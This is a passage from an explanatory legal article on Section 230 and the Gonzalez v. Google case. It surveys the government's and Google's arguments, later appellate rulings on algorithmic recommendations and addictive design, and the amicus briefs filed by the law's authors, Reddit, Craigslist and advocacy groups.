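The government also argued that an algorithm's even-handedness does not bring its recommendations under Section 230, because a recommendation is YouTube's own conduct whatever criteria YouTube uses. It thought those criteria could matter under the Antiterrorism Act, however, and the Supreme Court later relied on them in *Taamneh*. In a footnote, the government said the allegations in *Taamneh* were insufficient for aiding and abetting even with Section 230 set aside. Unlike *Taamneh*, *Gonzalez* included a claim of directly committing terrorism. Still, the government was asking the Court to preserve a claim that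 it expected to face "obstacles on the merits".

### Agreeing with half of Thomas

The government accepted two of Justice Thomas's criticisms in *Malwarebytes*. It agreed that courts had wrongly protected anything that resembled the work of a book or newspaper publisher, including altering the content, and had wrongly protected sites knowingly designed to facilitate crime. Its example was a 2016 First Circuit ruling for Backpage.com, a classified-advertising site. The plaintiffs alleged that Backpage had structured itself to help sex traffickers by accepting anonymous payments, not verifying email addresses and stripping identifying data from photographs. The court called these choices traditional publisher functions. The government said the ruling was wrong because the plaintiffs were suing over Backpage's own policies and design.

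The government rejected Thomas's suggestion that Section 230 might bar only strict liability and leave distributor liability intact. It acknowledged that distributors face a different standard from newspapers, but said they still communicate the libel to others. Leading textbooks call libraries and newsstands "secondary publishers" for this reason. A claim that YouTube knowingly left a video up would therefore still treat YouTube as a publisher.

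The Department of Justice answered Thomas's argument from the obscenity provision in the same Act by saying it was unclear whether anyone could bring a civil suit under that provision. The right to sue that Thomas cited covers harm by common carriers, and the Act said that the provision did not make interactive computer services common carriers.

This weakens one of Thomas's supporting arguments. The textbooks are also good evidence, but they don't refute his point about *Stratton Oakmont*. The government itself explained that the court there had used "publisher" for those who, like newspapers, face strict liability. It is not clear why Congress, in rejecting that ruling, would have used the word more broadly than the court did.

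### Google's answer

Google replied in January 2023 that the government's distinction was inconsistent. According to Google, the government treated organising and displaying content as a basic part of running an online service when it discussed who created the videos, but treated much the same activity as something beyond publishing when it discussed recommendations. Google also argued that the distinction would expose search engines to liability, since ranking one page above another implies that users will find it more relevant.

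The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair. An editor who arranges other people's essays has not written them, but arranging them may still be a separate act. The objection about search is harder to answer. Every YouTube page puts some videos ahead of others, and if each placement implies something about what viewers will like, almost all hosting involves a recommendation. The government could have limited its theory to unrequested, personalised suggestions, but it would have needed a basis in the statute for that limit.

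Malcolm Stewart, a deputy solicitor general, argued for the government in February alongside the family's lawyer, according to Certpool's *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al. v. Google LLC*. Justice Elena Kagan told him that his position would create "a world of lawsuits", because content always comes with choices about presentation and priority. The limits in the government's position make such suits harder to win, but a company would still have to pay to defend them.

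### Recommendations as the platform's own speech

The Court sent *Gonzalez* back in May 2023 without choosing between these positions. Its next important statement about feeds came in July 2024 in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a First Amendment case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. The majority wrote that a platform engages in its own expression when it compiles and curates other people's posts. It expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour.

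The next day, the Court declined to hear *Doe v. Snap*, in which a teenager alleged that a teacher had used Snapchat to groom him and that the app's design was partly to blame. Lower courts had dismissed his claims against Snap under Section 230. Thomas dissented, and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him, the first time another justice had signed one of Thomas's opinions on the section. Thomas complained that platforms call their feeds their own speech when they want constitutional protection and other people's speech when they face liability. He did not endorse the government's test, but his complaint supports a similar reading of the section.

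In August 2024, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to hold that Section 230 did not protect an algorithm's recommendations. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old, had died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had shown her a video of it on her personalised "For You" page. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, who had filed a brief in *Gonzalez*, sued the company. The court reasoned from *Moody* that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, TikTok's recommendation was its own speech, not information from someone else. It suggested that the result might differ if Nylah had found the video by searching.

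The Third Circuit reached a result close to the government's, but its reasoning was different. The government distinguished the message implied by YouTube's recommendations from ISIS's video, and argued that courts should not hold YouTube responsible for hosting the video. The Third Circuit treated the recommendations themselves as TikTok's speech and did not adopt the rule that a court must imagine the video on another site. In a separate opinion closer to Thomas's view, Judge Paul Matey argued that Section 230 does not cover the knowing distribution and targeted recommendation of harmful videos.

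*Moody*'s First Amendment reasoning may not carry over to Section 230. A feed can be TikTok's expression under the First Amendment while the videos in it remain "information provided by another", just as an anthology expresses its editor's taste even though other people wrote everything in it. The government's narrower claim, that only the recommendation belongs to the platform, avoids this problem. Techdirt, a technology blog that defends Section 230, called the *Anderson* decision "pure poppycock".

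### Recommendations as publishing

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in February 2025. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, a pastor murdered with eight other people at a Charleston church in 2015, alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the gunman by showing him racist material. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims. It reasoned that arranging and sorting content is part of publishing it, just as newspaper editors decide what belongs on the front page.

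The Fourth Circuit's decision in *M.P.* was awkward for the government, which had relied on *Henderson*, an earlier ruling by the same court. In *M.P.* the court found that the plaintiff was seeking to hold Facebook responsible for improper content, since the harm she alleged came from what the racist posts said. One could say the same of a suit over a recommended ISIS video. The government would presumably reply that a company can avoid liability by no longer recommending the video, without removing it. But the Fourth Circuit did not accept that arranging content is separate from publishing it.

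A New York appeals court also rejected the distinction that July. After Payton Gendron killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo in May 2022, survivors and relatives sued the social media companies whose products, they said, had addicted and radicalised him. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, dismissed the claims by three votes to two, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*.

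The majority declined to follow *Anderson* and used *Moody* against the plaintiffs. According to Casemine's summary, the majority reasoned that a recommendation is either the publication of other people's content, which Section 230 protects, or the platform's own editorial speech, which the First Amendment protects. The judges described this as "Heads I win, Tails you lose". A plaintiff who uses the government's theory to get past Section 230 may therefore face a serious obstacle in the First Amendment. But the First Amendment does not protect everything a company communicates, and it might not cover the government's example of a recommendation that amounts to illegal help for terrorists.

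### The Buffalo ruling and the turn to product design

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissals by four votes to three on 23 November 2026 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). For Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit, the short unsigned majority opinion relied on causation rather than Section 230, holding that Gendron's crime was so extraordinary that it broke any link to the platforms' design. The court relied on Section 230 only for Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan, because the plaintiffs had never specified what was addictive about those services. A footnote limited the causation ruling to cases in which addictive features harmed the killer and not the plaintiffs directly.

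The separate opinions were less favourable to the companies than the result. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). Four of the seven judges therefore accepted that part of the case. Halligan also wrote that the court's earlier endorsement of a "traditional editorial functions" test "does little to answer" whether modern platforms' conduct counts as such a function, which leaves the status of recommendation algorithms open in New York.

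Halligan also saw a weakness in the design theory. One could read the complaints as calling the platforms defective partly because of the racist material they made available, and the plaintiffs accepted that this content was a necessary part of the causal chain. Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, would have let the claims against the larger companies proceed. According to Peltz, the dissenters noted that Gendron had called himself an online "addict" in his diary.

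These claims draw more on the government's argument about design than on its argument about implied messages. A plaintiff who argues that a feed is built to be compulsive can try to leave the content of particular posts out of the case, which the Gonzalez family could not do. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit let thousands of such suits over young users proceed against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, according to KSL's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits*. The panel did not adopt the government's distinction. It held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt objected that the section's main value had been to end meritless cases early.

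The Ninth Circuit's older rule on recommendations is also under challenge. Two women have asked the full court to rehear their suit, which alleges that Facebook's algorithms played a part in the destruction of their villages during the genocide of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar. Meta replied that the court did not need to revisit its reading of Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

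MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported on 14 August that Meta had also asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state's attorney general pursue claims that the company designed its services to addict young users. Meta argued that both the First Amendment and Section 230 bar such suits. The petition raises Section 230 before the justices again, but they could decide this case about addictive design without saying whether the section protects the recommendation of a particular video.

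## The other outside briefs, from Section 230's authors to Reddit's moderators

The US government's brief was one of 79 from outsiders on the Supreme Court's docket in *Gonzalez*. Outsiders had filed 31 by 7 December 2022, a week after the family's main brief, and another 48 in January 2023, in the week after Google's. The docket labels only the government's brief and the neutral ones, but the Court's deadlines make it fairly clear whom the others supported. Outsiders backing the family or neither party had to file soon after the family's brief, while those backing Google filed after Google's.

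| Position | Briefs |
|---|---|
| For Google | 48 |
| For the family | 19 |
| For neither party | 11 |
| US government, for vacating the judgment | 1 |

A brief filed for neither party can still oppose one side's position, as the Institute for Free Speech (2022) did when it argued that Google's reading of Section 230 undermines free expression. Google had support across party lines, including from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the former Republican senator Rick Santorum.

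The number of briefs on each side is weak evidence of who was right. Many of Google's supporters were companies that Section 230 protects, or their trade groups. The family's supporters included the American Association for Justice, whose members are the trial lawyers who would bring the lawsuits.

### The authors of the law

Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Christopher Cox, a Republican, wrote Section 230 as members of the House of Representatives. Wyden was a senator by the time they filed their brief for Google, in which they argued that the section protects targeted recommendations "to the same extent" as other ways of presenting content. Wyden's office summarised their reasons in *Sen. Wyden and former Rep. Cox Urge Supreme Court To Uphold Precedent* (2023). Congress wanted to encourage innovation in presenting and moderating content, and services rely on algorithms as much to remove undesirable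 posts as to suggest appealing ones. Internet companies were also already recommending content when the law took effect in 1996.

Wyden and Cox wrote that YouTube had tried in good faith to detect ISIS videos and failed, and they named three kinds of claim that Section 230 does not bar. One concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The parents of boys who died in a car crash alleged that the filter had encouraged reckless driving, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit let them sue. The others concerned Amazon's delivery of defective goods and websites that took bookings for illegal home rentals. In all three, the plaintiff can explain what the company did wrong without objecting to anything a user said. The Gonzalez family could not do that, because YouTube's recommendations would not have harmed them if the videos had been about cooking.

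This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it doesn't resolve every case. Someone who claims a feed is addictive is also complaining about a product's design, but the feed consists of other people's posts.

Under the Supreme Court's usual approach, it should matter very little that these arguments came from the law's authors. In a 2011 vaccine case, *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that legislative history from after a law's passage is "a contradiction in terms" and not a legitimate way to interpret the law. The House adopted the Cox-Wyden amendment by 420 votes to 4, and the other members voted on its text, not on what two colleagues would say about it 27 years later. Wyden and Cox are more useful as witnesses to what online services were doing in 1996, which other people can check. But even if recommendations were common then, that doesn't show that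 the word "publisher" covers them.

In September 2023, Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, published an article in Fortune whose headline credited the Supreme Court with providing "much-needed certainty" about the law. The headline gave the Court too much credit, because the Court had declined to interpret the law. Less than a year later, the Third Circuit ruled against TikTok in *Anderson*.

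### Users who recommend

Reddit, which filed jointly with some of its volunteer moderators, wrote about users, while most of Google's supporters wrote about companies. Reddit's site consists of thousands of forums on particular subjects. Volunteers write and enforce most of each forum's rules, and readers vote posts up or down, which largely determines what other readers see. People with no connection to the company therefore do much of the recommending.

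Reddit argued that Section 230(c)(1) protects any "provider or user" in the same words, so a rule that excluded recommendations from that protection would apply to users too. People who vote for a post and moderators who decide which posts stay up could then face lawsuits over what those posts say.

Courts already apply Section 230 to individuals. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that the section protected a woman who had posted another person's allegedly libellous article about a doctor to online discussion groups. New Hampshire's highest court held in 2022 that the section protected people who had retweeted a post about a teacher. At the oral argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked the family's lawyer whether the law would protect her if she retweeted an ISIS video.

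The family had a partial answer. Few people who vote for a post would meet the Antiterrorism Act's requirement of knowing and substantial help, and on the family's account of libel law, voting for a post would not count as publishing it, so a voter would have a good defence without Section 230. But an unpaid moderator would still need a lawyer to present that defence, and has more reason than Google to stop moderating instead.

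Whether a rule would cover users who vote on posts also depends on the theory of recommendations behind it. The family's question concerned *targeted* recommendations, and someone who votes for a post does not choose who will see it, so a rule limited to targeting might not cover voters. The government's theory is harder to limit, because if a suggestion on YouTube carries an implied message, an upvote conveys approval at least as clearly.

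In its *Amicus Brief*, the libertarian Reason Foundation suggested a different limit. It accepted that a user who expressly adopts someone else's content as their own may lose protection for it, but argued that identifying, organising or recommending content falls well short of adopting it. It considered YouTube's algorithm a more sophisticated version of the choices that bloggers and chatroom moderators make by hand. This limit would protect Reddit's voters, but it would also protect YouTube in most cases, so it wouldn't help anyone who wants to treat the two differently.

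Reddit's argument seems stronger to me than most of the others on Google's side because it relies on the statute's words rather than on a forecast.

### Code, reviews, jobs and classified ads

Other companies described services that have little in common with YouTube. Microsoft cited GitHub, its software-sharing site, which then had 94 million developers and suggests projects to them based on their earlier work. Yelp explained that it analyses user reviews and recommends the more reliable ones. If it had to display every review equally to avoid liability, business owners could flood it with praise for themselves. The job sites ZipRecruiter and Indeed defended matching vacancies to job seekers. A job seeker cheated by a fake employer might blame the site for suggesting the vacancy, even though the suggestion was only meant to spare her thousands of irrelevant ones.

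Meta argued that nearly every decision about how to sort or display a post could count as recommending it, so a service that lost protection for recommendations could face claims over almost everything it hosts.

Craigslist (2023) gave the most detailed version of this argument. Its classified-advertising site looks much as it did in the 1990s and relies mainly on what users enter. When someone searches for "classic cars", Craigslist still has to decide whether newer, cheaper or more relevant advertisements come first, though the user can then change the order. Someone looking for a flat can tick a box marked "dogs ok", and someone who types "com" gets a menu offering "computer", "comics" and "commercial". Craigslist asked whether the box or the menu would turn search results into recommendations. If so, a site would lose protection by making its search tool more helpful.

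The brief made a similar point about moderation. Both sides accepted that Section 230 protects good-faith decisions to remove offensive material. Removing one post makes the others more prominent, so one could describe leaving them up as a recommendation.

These examples show that search and recommendation overlap, but they don't prove that the two are indistinguishable. A person who ticks "dogs ok" has asked for flats that accept dogs, whereas a viewer whose next video starts automatically hasn't asked for it. The Integrity Institute, which supported neither party, explained how large platforms use algorithms and urged the justices to distinguish between those algorithms by the kind of recommendation they make. Craigslist itself asked the Court to make clear that services like Craigslist were protected if it did distinguish search from recommendation, a request that makes sense only if some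 such distinction is possible.

Craigslist had a stronger argument against the family's theory about web addresses. The theory would protect Google's general search engine but not Craigslist's search tool, because the tool links to Craigslist's own pages. Craigslist added that its addresses typically include the title the advertiser wrote, so even the claim that the site created them is doubtful.

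Litigation costs are also a greater threat to smaller companies. According to *Gonzalez v. Google Pro Google Amicus Summaries* (2023), compiled by the technology trade group NetChoice, the American Action Forum argued that immunity protects new companies from ruinous legal expenses. Google and Meta can afford years of litigation that would bankrupt a new competitor, so narrowing Section 230 might strengthen the largest platforms.

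Google's supporters disagreed about whether customers could sue an online marketplace over defective goods. Wyden and Cox, like the government, accepted that they could. Craigslist called the reasoning of the main ruling on the subject "dubious" and argued that such claims punish a site for publishing an advertisement. It also made a narrower argument, which seems better, that it never handles the goods or the payment and doesn't know whether a sale took place.

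### Lawful speech

Civil liberties groups filed three briefs supporting Google, worried more about people whose lawful posts might disappear than about companies. The ACLU filed with Daphne Keller, a Stanford specialist in platform law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2023), a digital-rights group, filed with library associations and the Internet Archive, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) filed with six technologists.

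They argued that a service cannot display content without recommending it. Something has to appear at the top of a page, and a site with millions of posts has to choose which ones to show. Even listing them by date favours the newest. If ordering content creates liability, a service can avoid that liability only by carrying less content or by giving up on helping people find it. CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors Gonzalez v. Google amicus brief*, a summary from the University of California institute where one of the six technologists works, warned that services would avoid new algorithms that help people find things and would have strong incentives to limit speech.

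The second fear arises because a platform earns almost nothing from any single post but bears the whole cost of a lawsuit over it. When it can't easily tell whether a post is unlawful, removing it is cheaper than risking a suit. Mistakes are easy to predict with terrorism, because news reports and evidence of war crimes can contain the same footage as propaganda. In 2017, while trying to remove extremist videos, YouTube also took down footage that activists had collected to document the war in Syria. Section 230 protected YouTube at the time, and the threat of damages would presumably have made it more cautious still.

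The best evidence for over-removal comes from the 2018 amendment on sex trafficking. Within days of Congress passing it, Craigslist closed its personal advertisements in the United States, saying it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. It thus removed lawful advertisements, including those of people looking for a date, to avoid liability for unlawful ones. But the amendment made sites liable for hosting, with criminal penalties, which neither the family's theory nor the government's would have done.

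Since the *Anderson* decision in August 2024, TikTok and its competitors have lacked assured protection for recommendations in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but they have not abandoned personalised feeds there. This counts against the most alarming predictions, though it is weak evidence about what would happen after a national ruling, because the companies may expect to win on other grounds.

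Free-speech groups had different concerns. The ACLU worried that fear of lawsuits would lead companies to delete too much, while the Institute for Free Speech worried that immunity lets them delete whatever they like. The Institute argued that Congress had meant to give users more control over what they see, but courts had instead given platforms more control over what users can say. Narrowing the immunity could reduce the removals that concerned the Institute and increase those that concerned the ACLU.

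The consumer group Public Knowledge supported Google, but its legal director, John Bergmayer, said YouTube had been wrong to publish terrorist videos. He said the spread of extremist content needed a policy response, but that Congress had to provide it. That position is consistent, although it offers nothing to people already harmed.

### The case for letting people sue

Several of the family's supporters denied that these predictions should affect the outcome. Free Speech For People (2022), a legal advocacy group, argued that Google's recommendations are information that Google itself provides, because Google, not its users, controls the algorithms. It also argued that policy concerns can't justify reading an immunity into Section 230 that isn't there. If Public Knowledge is right that any changes should come from Congress, then courts also shouldn't broaden the section to avoid bad results.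 But both sides claimed to be following the text, and this principle doesn't show which side read it correctly.

Republican legislators mostly attacked the courts' reading of Section 230. Senator Josh Hawley argued that the law leaves distributor liability intact, an argument the family's lawyers had put aside. Senator Ted Cruz and other members of Congress supported neither party but also wanted a narrower reading. They criticised a 2008 ruling that had protected Craigslist from a suit over discriminatory housing advertisements, and Craigslist complained about the criticism.

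The Institute for Free Speech added an argument based on the section's structure. A neighbouring provision protects services that remove objectionable material, but only if they act in good faith. If (c)(1) already protects every editorial decision, including removal, the good-faith condition would rarely matter. This is a serious objection to the "traditional editorial functions" test. It has less force against Google's position on recommendations, since (c)(1) could be read to cover promoting a post but not deleting one.

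The states had a separate interest because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws. A broad reading therefore limits what state legislatures and attorneys general can do. Tennessee led a group of states that objected to this, and the Texas Attorney General argued in a separate brief that the section does not shield Google's recommendations. The Gonzalez family's claims arose under federal law, but the states were mainly concerned with how the ruling would affect other cases, such as the one Nevada later brought against Meta over addictive design.

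Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed a brief with Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had released internal company documents in 2021. They focused on recommendation systems that companies design to hold attention, and on what those systems do to children. Their complaint was about how a company selects videos rather than about any particular video. This partly answers the companies' examples, because a job site that suggests suitable vacancies isn't usually trying to keep people looking for work. A court would still need a basis for that distinction in Section 230, which does not mention a service's motives.

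The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the sharing of intimate images without consent, filed with legal scholars and objected to courts using Section 230 to excuse platforms' own conduct. In *Herrick v. Grindr*, for example, Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend had impersonated him on Grindr, a dating app, and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick repeatedly asked Grindr to stop it, then sued over the app's lack of safety features. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred most of his claims. Predictions about the future of the internet tend to leave out the harm people like him suffer under the present rule.

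Tawainna Anderson's brief gave the most concrete example of that harm. In October 2022, three weeks after the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Gonzalez*, a federal judge in Philadelphia relied on Section 230 to dismiss her lawsuit against TikTok over her daughter's death, and wrote that the wisdom of such immunity was a question for Congress. She filed her brief six weeks later. Her case fit the Gonzalez family's theory better than their own did, because she could identify the viewer, the video and the feed that delivered it, while the family had never identified anyone who joined the Paris attacks because of a YouTube recommendation.

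Some of these outsiders have since filed briefs in other cases. TechFreedom (2026) cited its *Gonzalez* brief when it supported the platforms in the New York litigation over the Buffalo shooting. In March 2026, Senator Josh Hawley urged the Supreme Court, in *Amicus Brief of Senator Josh Hawley in Support of Petitioners* (2026), to hear *Doe v. X Corp.*, in which the Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 protected X, formerly Twitter. According to his office, in *Hawley Urges Supreme Court to Hear Section 230 Case* (2026), the company had knowingly hosted child sexual abuse material. Because that case concerns hosting after notice, it raises the question about distributors that the Gonzalez family's lawyers had left out of their case.
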